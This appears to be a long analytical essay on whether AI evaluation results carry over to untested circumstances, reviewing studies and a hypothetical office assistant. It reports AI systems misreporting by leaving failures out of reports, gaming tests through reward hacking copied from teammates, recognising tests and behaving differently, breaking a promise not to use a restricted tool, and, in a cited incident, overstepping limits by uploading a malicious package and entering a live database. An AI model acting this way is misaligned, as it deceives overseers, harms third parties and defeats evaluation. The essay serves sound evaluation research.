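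It is often unclear where a case belongs on this scale. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that others had trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities.

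The labels have two further problems. Researchers often get deceptive answers by putting a model in a fictional scenario, where it may be playing a part without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer may not be a lie. Some researchers avoid questions of intent by looking only for statements the model takes to be false, but they still have to establish what it believes.

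A detector that catches every reflex might miss a deliberate plan, and a test set that mixes the two wouldn't reveal this. Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. This takes more work than labelling a single transcript, because whether behaviour is a reflex or a plan depends on what the model would have done in other circumstances.

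### When both too little and too much cause failure

Some categories fail because testers assume that more of a quality is always better. If they assume this about caution, a very cautious system that makes bad decisions looks like an exception. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace this assumption with an ideal band, the range of a propensity within which a system is likely to succeed at a given task.

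One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is best. A reckless system will choose the $500 gamble, and a timid one will take the $10. On a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion, the band runs from −3 to 1.

Their formula is called bilogistic because it multiplies two logistic curves, which are S-shaped curves between 0 and 1. One curve rises near the lower limit of the band, *l*, and the other falls near the upper limit, *u*. For a system with propensity θ,

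probability of success = σ(*s*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*s*(*u* − θ)) / σ(*sr*)²,

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) and *r* is half the width of the band. Dividing by σ(*sr*)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle. The steepness is *s* = *a* + exp(1/*r*) − 1, where *a* is a basic steepness for the task. This makes the curves steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability at each limit close to one half.

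With *a* at 1, the example has *r* = 2 and *s* = 1.65. At θ = 0 the probability of success is

0.993 × 0.839 / 0.930 ≈ 0.90.

| Aversion to risk, θ | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes a standard one for ability, in which more is always better. The new category therefore includes the old one as a special case.

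Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities improve predictions on six existing benchmarks not designed to measure them, including law-school and civil-service examinations. For each of 12 models, they used ratings of the abilities each question required to train a classifier to predict which questions the model would get right. Adding ratings for three propensities raised the classifier's accuracy, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the probes, by an average of 0.019 on benchmarks left out of its training, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. When the training included other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

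This revision helped most with unfamiliar cases, as a good one should, but the improvement was small. The classifier also didn't use the bilogistic formula, so the result is better evidence for taking propensities into account than for the exact shape of the curve.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since used this approach to build a set of 8,376 test items covering 28 propensities. One language model wrote the items, each with an intended band, and another judged each item's band without seeing the intended one. The intended and judged bands matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2 per cent. This comparison checks the items and doesn't measure any AI system's propensities. Every intended band extends to one end of the scale, so a single item can detect too much of a propensity or too little,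 but not both.

The battery tests separately for valuing power and for needing it, which is one of several distinctions it takes from human psychology. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether this distinction holds for AI systems.

### Asking the office assistant directly

The office assistant's testers can now choose between their two categories by asking it a question. "Dishonest" predicts that the assistant will deny a failure it left out of its report, while "leaves out bad news unless asked" predicts that it will admit the failure. The testers set up new jobs with a deadline and a hidden failure, and whenever the report omits the failure, they ask, "Did every step succeed?" They need about 110 runs to get 60 omissions, and the assistant admits the failure in 57 of those 60.

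That is 95 per cent, with a plausible range of about 86 to 99 per cent if the runs are independent. An assistant that denied its omissions even half the time would almost never produce such a result. The new category correctly predicted held-out cases that "dishonest" got wrong.

But "unless asked" is itself an exception, and a sceptic could say that the testers have only renamed "dishonest except when asked". The new category is justified if it also avoids exceptions elsewhere. A dishonest assistant should sometimes write false statements in its reports, such as "all e-mails sent", while one that only omits things should not. The testers can check the reports they already have for such statements.

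They also need to ask the same question after runs in which every step succeeded, in case the assistant always confesses to something. A vaguer question, such as "How did it go?", might get fewer admissions. They have tested only failed steps, so the category "bad news" is still a guess, and the pattern might not extend to a cost overrun or an angry reply from a client.

The result doesn't explain why the assistant leaves failures out. It may have learned to write upbeat reports when a deadline is near, or it may be trying to keep the user from finding out. In some runs, the testers could tell it that the user will receive a separate list of failures. If it then reports them itself, its reporting probably depends on what it expects the user to find out. The testers should also keep the three denials in the count instead of setting them aside as glitches.

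A user who can't see a failure has little reason to ask about one, so an office would have to make the question a routine part of every job. If the assistant behaves there as it did in the tests, it will leave out about 55 per cent of hidden failures under a deadline and, when asked, deny about one in twenty of those, so roughly 3 per cent of these hidden failures would still go unreported.

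## Extending the conclusion to circumstances not tested

An office considering buying the assistant wants to know how many failed steps the assistant would leave unreported in the office's own work. The testers have omission rates for four combinations of deadline and visibility, but the office's jobs won't come in the same proportions as the tests, and some may be unlike anything the testers tried. The office can correct for the proportions by using a record of its jobs to reweight the four rates. To predict what the assistant will do in a new kind of job, it also needs a reason to think that the tested jobs are a good guide to the new one.

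### Reweighting the tested circumstances

In the held-out test, the assistant left out 55 per cent of failures when the user had stated a deadline and couldn't see the failure, and 1.7 per cent in the other three groups combined. If *w* is the share of the office's failures that occur under a deadline and out of the user's sight, the overall omission rate in per cent is

55*w* + 1.7(1 − *w*).

| Share of failures with a deadline and out of sight | Overall omission rate |
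|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% |
| 25%, as in the test | 15% |
| 40% | 23% |

The test average of 15 per cent would therefore mislead an office at either end of this table.

The main source of error also depends on the office. The 55 per cent rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 68 per cent, and the 1.7 per cent rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.8 per cent. In the office with a 40 per cent share, uncertainty about the higher rate matters more, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 18 to 28 per cent because of it. In the office with a 5 per cent share, the same uncertainty gives an overall rate between 3.7 and 5.0 per cent, while uncertainty about the lower rate gives one between about 3 and 7 per cent. That office would learn more from extra runs of its ordinary jobs than from extra runs of the notorious ones.

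Reweighting assumes that the rate within each group is the same in the office as in the test. If deadlines in the office are much harsher than those in the test, 55 per cent may be the wrong figure to weight. Most of Williams and colleagues' largest errors in predicting ChatGPT's behaviour arose this way, because their test software differed from the real product.

It also assumes that every job in the office belongs to a group the testers tried. Suppose a tenth of failures in the first office occur in a kind of job they didn't try, and the omission rate for the other failures is 4.3 per cent. These contribute 3.9 percentage points to the overall rate. The untested jobs could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the overall rate could be between 3.9 and 13.9 per cent. More runs of the tested jobs can't narrow that range.

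### Why a few tests are enough for a car

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that testers rarely have good grounds for filling such a gap when the claim is as broad as "this system is safe". Their argument has four premises:

1. Calling an agent safe is a claim about every situation in which someone might realistically use it and it could do harm, which is a vast range.
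2. A few tests can support a claim about such a range only if the system behaves in much the same way in the untested situations. A car does, so a few tests can show that it is safe to drive.
3. A language-model agent doesn't behave similarly enough across situations, or at least nobody can assume that it does.
4. A few serious lapses can make an agent unsafe, so predicting its behaviour correctly in most situations isn't enough.

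They conclude that a claim about an agent's safety needs evidence from many different situations, and that nobody currently has enough.

The car example works because engineers already know the few factors that affect braking, such as speed, load and the grip of the road. Like Curie with her radium salt, they can rely on a few tests because earlier work showed which differences matter. The argument would therefore be much weaker if researchers found an equally short list of factors that affect how language models behave.

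The third premise combines the claim that behaviour differs too much between situations, which needs evidence, with the claim that testers may not assume similarity without evidence, which is easier to defend. Most of the evidence in the paper concerns a related assumption, that a model's answers about a written scenario show what it would do as an agent with tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a questionnaire that tells a model it will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to pick out the same news from an e-mail about a software update, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would suggest self-copying as an option. They also cite studies in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

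They accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrower claims about specific risks in chat. For broader claims, they suggest first trying a test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, across various scaffolds and situations. A test must catch these models to be of any use, though it could still miss a tendency that nobody planted.

### A pattern that carried over to new fields

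An agent's answers may change with the question but still depend on something more stable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's degree of belief could be that stable factor. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the villain in the party game Werewolf, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Each case came with 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

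Twelve of the decisions formed matched sets of three. A model might be told that it should screen anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of disease, that missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy person, or that a bet on the disease wins nine points or loses one. Someone who wants the best average result should use the same 10 per cent threshold in all three.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers, and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. The probability of acting then depends on how *z* compares with the threshold τ:

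log odds of acting = *a* + *b*(log odds of *z* − log odds of τ).

Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 5 and the model estimates a patient's chance of disease at 15 per cent. It will recommend screening about 91 per cent of the time if the threshold is 10 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the time if the threshold is 20 per cent. If the formula also holds for the model's bets about Werewolf, the same values of *a* and *b* will predict those bets.

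To find out, the researchers estimated *a* and *b* from two ways of posing the decision and used them to predict the answers for the third. They did the same with fields, and with both at once. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation in the answers that the predictions explain. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average. R² was about 0.6 to 0.8 for the most capable models, and predictions for weaker models were considerably less accurate. Weaker models also often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule, while the strongest largely treated the two alike.

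This is good evidence against a blanket claim that language models are too erratic for anyone to predict in new settings. But Smolin and Wilder had an advantage, because to predict a decision about a patient they first estimated *z* from the model's other answers about that same patient. The link between belief and action carried over to new fields, but an observer would still have to find out what the model believed about each new case. For the best models, this could be as simple as asking for a probability, which gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

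Even then, a belief measured in one session may not hold in the next. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their probability estimates came from which line of reasoning they happened to write.

The decisions were also single choices between two options, and the instructions usually gave the model a clear rule to follow. An R² of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and a few serious lapses could account for some of it. The result is somewhat encouraging for someone who wants to use one of these models to screen patients in a new field of medicine, but it has much less bearing on whether the model would hide a mistake.

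### Measuring how far a description carries

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, studied the same problem with a stricter comparison. They call behaviour portable if it depends only on the features of a decision that affect its payoffs, however someone words the rest. They used seven standard decisions from experimental economics, such as the dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. For each one they wrote 40 versions with different stories but the same payoffs. They then measured portability as follows:

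1. Vary the sums of money at random and record what the model does in each version.
2. Choose some versions as sources, and fit a formula that predicts the model's action from the sums alone.
3. Fit a formula of the same type to data from a version that is not among the sources.
4. Apply both formulas to further data from that new version, and compare the results.

Each formula yields pairs, made up of a predicted action and the action the model really took. Let *P* be the distribution of pairs from the source formula and *Q* the distribution from the formula fitted to the new version. The researchers compare them by their total variation distance,

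TV(*P*, *Q*) = the largest value of |average of *f* under *P* − average of *f* under *Q*|,

where *f* can be any way of scoring a pair from 0 to 1. If the distance is 0.05, replacing the new formula with the old one can't change the average score by more than 0.05, whichever scoring method an evaluator prefers.

| Decision | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Guessing a number relative to other players' guesses | about 0.20 |
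| Two-player games with a table of payoffs | about 0.20 |
| Contributing to a common fund | 0.46 |
| Offering a split that the other player can reject | 0.48 |
| Dividing money with someone who has no say | 0.53 |
| Trusting another player with money | 0.53 |

GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two versions of Llama 3.1, all fairly small or old models, had an overall average of 0.349. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.326 but made their results worse in the splitting game with rejection. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, scored between 0.05 and 0.13 on the lotteries, the guessing game and the payoff tables. The researchers didn't try it on the four social games, where the other models did worst.

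The stories did matter, but the distances alone make their influence look larger than it was. If one formula always predicted a gift of $40 and the other always predicted $43, the distance could be as high as 1, because a scoring method can treat any two different predictions as opposites. So a distance of 0.53 doesn't mean that the old formula got half of its predictions wrong. Dong and colleagues also found that knowing the story as well as the sums explained only another 3 per cent of the variation in actions when the models reasoned step by step, and 8 per cent when they didn't.

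The evaluator also has to judge whether a story is irrelevant. A person might reasonably give more to a colleague than to a stranger, even with the same money at stake, and a model may treat "Employee 47" and "Player A" as different kinds of partner. This could help explain why lotteries, where the choice depends mostly on the sums, were so much more portable than gifts. If the evaluator holds that only the money matters, and that one pattern of choices is best for each set of payoffs, then a model that responds differently to two stories must be wrong in at least one of them, though a portable model could be wrong in both.

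Smolin and Wilder had newer models, clearer rules and other answers about each case to work from, so their better results don't contradict these results. Together, the two studies suggest that predictions extend furthest beyond the tested circumstances when the task specifies what should determine the answer. "Share this fairly" specifies much less than "screen if the risk is above 10 per cent". The office assistant's instructions may likewise specify how to attach a file but leave open how much bad news to put in a report.

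### A circumstance that solo tests leave out

In the experiments described so far, the researchers at least knew which new circumstance they wanted to extend their conclusions to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes one that testers could easily overlook. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task properly.

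Of the agents running gpt-5.6-luna alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents with the same model into teams that shared a record of everyone's code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. In these teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated when their record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

No number of solo runs would have revealed this. If a company put the model into teams where half of the agents saw an accepted cheat and half saw only honest work, about 49 per cent of the agents would cheat, seven times the solo rate. That figure is easy to calculate by reweighting, but only after someone has measured the 94 per cent rate among agents that see an accepted cheat.

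The problems themselves could have caused some of the gap, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may tempt its teammates too. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises a similar doubt about real cases, where the agents that found a message board full of exploits had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid therefore ran a further experiment that controlled what each agent saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

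"Working in a team" was a poor description of the circumstance in which agents cheated. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one extra sentence in their instructions, which said that code was labelled accepted when it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when the record was empty and that sentence was missing. A tester who had compared teams with individuals could easily have attributed the sentence's effect to teamwork.

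Vaid considers whether the label acts as permission or the teammate's code simply shows how to cheat. Changing only the label, to show that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which supports the first explanation. But 68 per cent is still high, so the example itself probably matters too. In untested circumstances, a manager's casual approval of a shortcut might be enough to prompt cheating if permission matters most, while a web page that explains the trick might be enough if the method does.

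Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't establish that Claude models in general resist bad examples, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's own tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary work.

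### One record, several dispositions

Before Vaid's experiment, a record of little cheating when working alone was compatible with at least two dispositions, one to follow the rule whatever others do and the other to follow it until a teammate gets away with breaking it. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses that differ about unobserved cases, as with "green" and "grue".

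Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, explain the problem of extending a conclusion to untested circumstances with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quus", a rule that gives the usual sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Saying that the person has a disposition to add doesn't settle which rule they follow, because their past answers also fit a disposition to follow quus.

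Barman and colleagues report something like quus in language models trained on addition. The models were nearly perfect on sums as long as those in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) produced the problem deliberately by training hundreds of small networks on simple artificial tasks that more than one rule could solve perfectly. Networks with the same perfect score then followed different rules on new kinds of input.

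Underdetermination affects every generalisation, so it is not enough reason to distrust a particular one. A quus-like rule for the melting point of copper could match every measurement so far and differ in untested cases, but chemists have no reason to take it seriously. An objection to a claim about an agent is worth testing when the agent could plausibly have acquired the rival disposition.

The office assistant's two possible dispositions are both plausible: a habit of writing upbeat reports near a deadline when no failure is in view, and concealment of failures that would displease the user. Both fit the held-out test, since a deadline makes a failure more unwelcome and a visible failure is pointless to hide. They differ in two untested circumstances:

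| New circumstance | If it is a habit | If it is concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, failure out of sight, but an auditor will check every job next week | Leaves out about half of the failures | Leaves out few |
| No deadline, failure out of sight, and the user has threatened to cancel the contract after one more failure | Leaves out few | Leaves out many |

Sixty runs in each new group would distinguish these dispositions better than thousands more in the original four, unless the assistant recognises the auditor as part of a test. The result would also affect where else the assistant needs watching. If it is disposed to conceal failures, any job with an angry client is a concern, but if it is acting from habit, the concern is mainly work near a deadline.

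### Whether looking inside closes the gap

Testers can't try every circumstance in which two dispositions differ, but with an AI model they can also examine the computations that produce its behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* emphasises that although behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, researchers have "perfect internal access" to the models.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that access to the parts doesn't show what the parts are for. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish navigate by electric fields and adjust their signals to avoid jamming one another. Researchers studied this by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. Others later watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much narrower signals, which led them to discover a filtering mechanism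 they would otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede see the same risk in probes meant to detect a language model's beliefs. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may instead be detecting what experts widely believe, because the two nearly always coincide in the training examples. It also can't easily distinguish believing a claim from accepting it for some purpose. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence throughout a trial but refuse to bet her house on it. An observer has to change the stakes and watch what she does to tell the difference.

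But observing behaviour doesn't establish how an agent will act in untested circumstances either. Friedman and Duede concede that behaviour in one context may not continue in another, and they regard the slower progress this implies as a reason for caution. Others think internal evidence is needed here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, holds that safety-critical uses require understanding mechanisms as well as behaviour. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, points out that different internal organisations can produce the same output, and describes an experiment in which altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of emotions changed how often it cheated, blackmailed and flattered. If one internal state affects several kinds of misbehaviour, finding it active in a new circumstance could warn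 testers before any misbehaviour occurs.

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this can work. Their networks behaved identically on familiar data, so their behaviour there couldn't reveal which rule each would follow elsewhere. But their attention patterns, which show which parts of an input a network uses, did predict the rule, even though the researchers recorded them only on familiar data.

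That result counts against the view that internal evidence adds little to behavioural evidence, but it also supports part of Friedman and Duede's case. The researchers had to watch how the networks behaved on unfamiliar data to learn that the patterns were a reliable sign. They also found that a pattern could work against the rule it predicted, so anyone who had inferred the rule from what the pattern seemed to do could have got it backwards.

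Li and colleagues had hundreds of similar networks doing simple tasks, whereas a company releasing a new model may have only a few earlier versions to compare it with. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) expresses hope that fully understanding a model would let researchers predict how it handles unfamiliar inputs, but describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current methods.

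Internal evidence about an AI model needs a track record before it can support a prediction. If an internal pattern had predicted the office assistant's omissions across many kinds of job and several earlier versions, its absence in a new kind of job would be a good reason to expect honest reports there. A pattern the developer had noticed only in circumstances 9 and 10 would need its own held-out test, as the deadline did.

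## When testing alters the agent or its behaviour

The calculations so far assume that each test run is a sample of what the agent would ordinarily do. This assumption fails if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test, if it learns from the test, or if someone changes it in response to the result.

### People who know they are being classified or watched

The philosopher Ian Hacking called it a "looping effect" when people change in response to a classification and the classification then has to change too. One of his main examples was multiple personality. Psychiatrists rarely diagnosed it until around 1970, when a few sensational cases revived interest. According to Hacking's essay *Making Up People* (2006), early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists encouraged patients to reveal more personalities, patients learned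 how they were supposed to behave, and other therapists came to expect the higher numbers. Psychiatrists also came to blame childhood abuse for the condition, and patients then began to recover memories of abuse.

Some of the increase may reflect only a change in what therapists chose to record. But if Hacking is right that the patients changed as well, a psychiatrist who had examined every patient in 1972 and generalised from them would still have been wrong about the patients of 1985.

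Observation can change behaviour much faster than that. In 2014 Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues published a study of a Canadian hospital where electronic counters recorded each use of the soap and sanitiser dispensers. Staff used each corridor dispenser 3.75 times an hour when an auditor could see it, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight. The auditors' counts would therefore have made staff look more careful than they usually were.

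Testers can't apply a standard correction for this. In another 2014 paper, Jim McCambridge and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of how taking part in research changes people's behaviour. Most of the studies found some effect, but their methods, settings and results varied too much to give a single figure.

### Whether AI systems recognise tests

"Evaluation awareness" is an AI system's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Joe Needham and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically, in 2025. They asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of AI agents at work.

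Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors. If a model gives one yes-or-no answer per record, its score is the average of the share of tests it identifies as tests and the share of real uses it identifies as real, so the score alone doesn't show how many tests it recognises. A model that scores 0.89 could recognise 80 per cent of tests and 98 per cent of real uses, or the reverse.

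A model may also notice fewer signs of a test when it hasn't been asked to look for them. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Waiting for a model to mention a test is not a reliable way to detect whether it is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones with scores above 0.7. However, a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to an honesty test. The strength of the internal signal also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The 93.9 per cent figure depends on the scoring scale. When the judge used a scale from 0 to 100 instead of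 0 to 3, it gave more than half of the answers from the fully trained Olmo models a score above zero.

An agent's recognition that it is being tested matters to the tester only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which open models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. The kind of test a model thinks it is taking may matter too. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B refused about 74 per cent of the time when it thought a request was a safety test, but thinking that the request was a test of its abilities predicted compliance.

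Researchers with access to a model's activations can sometimes counteract the effects of its recognising a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations and got it to behave in tests as it did with real users. They could confirm this because they had trained the difference into the model themselves. A tester who doesn't know how a model behaves in ordinary use can't check the result this way.

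### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of them. Only about 60 of 300 tests then show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 tests without a failure would normally put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, but here the limit is 3/60, or 5 per cent.

More generally, let *q* be the agent's failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test, and *r* the share of tests it recognises. The probability of seeing a failure in any one test is (1 − *r*)*q*. After *n* clean tests, the upper limit on *q* is therefore about

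3 / (*n*(1 − *r*)).

| Share of tests recognised | Upper limit on the failure rate in use after 300 clean tests | Clean tests needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 80% | 5% | 1,500 |
| 95% | 20% | 6,000 |
| 99% | 99% | 30,000 |

This calculation makes the usual assumptions that the tests are independent and cover a realistic mix of circumstances. It also assumes that the tests the agent doesn't recognise are as likely to provoke a failure as the ones it does. If the most tempting tests are also the most obvious, most of the 60 unrecognised tests will offer little temptation, and the true limit will be higher than 5 per cent. The testers also need a good estimate of *r*, because a small error in it changes the result greatly when *r* is high.

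The limit still holds under two other departures from the assumptions. If the agent sometimes fails even in tests it recognises, failures are easier to find, so 300 tests without a failure are still enough to justify it. If the agent sometimes mistakes real work for a test and behaves well as a result, its failure rate in use will be lower than *q*.

Failures in a test also set an upper limit on how common this kind of recognition can be. The office assistant left out the failed step in 33 of the 60 held-out runs with a deadline and a hidden failure, so it can have recognised the test and behaved well in at most 27, or 45 per cent. If recognition was no more common in the other three groups, their combined omission rate of 1.7 per cent could correspond to a rate of at most 1.7/0.55, or about 3 per cent, in ordinary use. This estimate ignores sampling error, but it shows that recognition could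 not have concealed a large problem in those groups unless it was much more common there.

### When believing it is a test makes behaviour worse

An agent that thinks nothing is real may see less reason to be careful. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had to break into a target computer and find a secret piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

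In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model repeatedly wrote that everything was a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and those copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

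Anthropic's first report, in July, attributed the attacks largely to the models' mistaken belief that the targets were part of the exercise. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote. To test whether this belief caused the attacks, its researchers replayed parts of the runs with changes to the evidence, the instructions or the models' reasoning.

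| Model | Change to the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | None | Stopped the attack in 5.5% of replays |
| Internal research model | Reasoning began with a statement that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning began with a statement that the internet was simulated | Stopped in 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence of a real system | No clear change in actions |
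| Mythos 5 | Explicit notice that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the target in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the system that access was forbidden | Acted in 23%, almost always only reading data |

The replays of the internal research model are the best evidence that belief can make behaviour worse, because they differed only in the opening of the model's reasoning. The opening may also have acted partly as a reminder to take care, since even a neutral opening raised the rate of stopping to 14 per cent.

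Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain in this way. In replays of the point where it was about to commit to the upload, stronger evidence that the target was real increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11 to 88 per cent of replays, but it went ahead about as often as before. It may have talked of a simulation partly to justify a plan it was already following. Opus 4.7 mostly accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, so the relevant belief was about permission.

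Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every severely harmful run, the model treated the environment as fake in some way. But this time the environment really was fake, so the runs don't show how often these models would attack systems they took to be real.

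Testers therefore can't assume that recognising a test always makes an agent look better than it is. They also can't dismiss misbehaviour in an obviously artificial test, because the agent may mistake real work for one. Anthropic suggests that training could encourage this mistake, since many training tasks are simulated and "this is simulated" is usually the correct conclusion there.

### Changing beliefs to learn what an agent responds to

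If an agent's beliefs about a test affect its behaviour, researchers can change those beliefs deliberately to find out what it is responding to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used this approach on models that learn by reinforcement, in which a grader, usually an automated one, scores their outputs. A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The two dispositions are underdetermined by that record, so the researchers made the grader and the developers disagree:

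1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They generated a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted, but not how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.
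4. They gave both copies the same task and compared how often each did what the grader supposedly wanted.

In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the job then turned out to be impossible without it. The researchers tested two checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

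| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the preferences changed the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise by a factor of about 2 and the late checkpoint's by a factor of about 68. Someone who tested only the late copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen a 9 per cent failure rate and might have called the model fairly honest.

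The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why the researchers didn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt. Models sometimes took such statements as a sign that they were being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code in the style users preferred. Changing only the belief about the grader didn't work either. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

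To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership, and used harmless questions of coding style to test whether the method could tell them apart. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The researchers still limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and the o3 checkpoints are not the released model.

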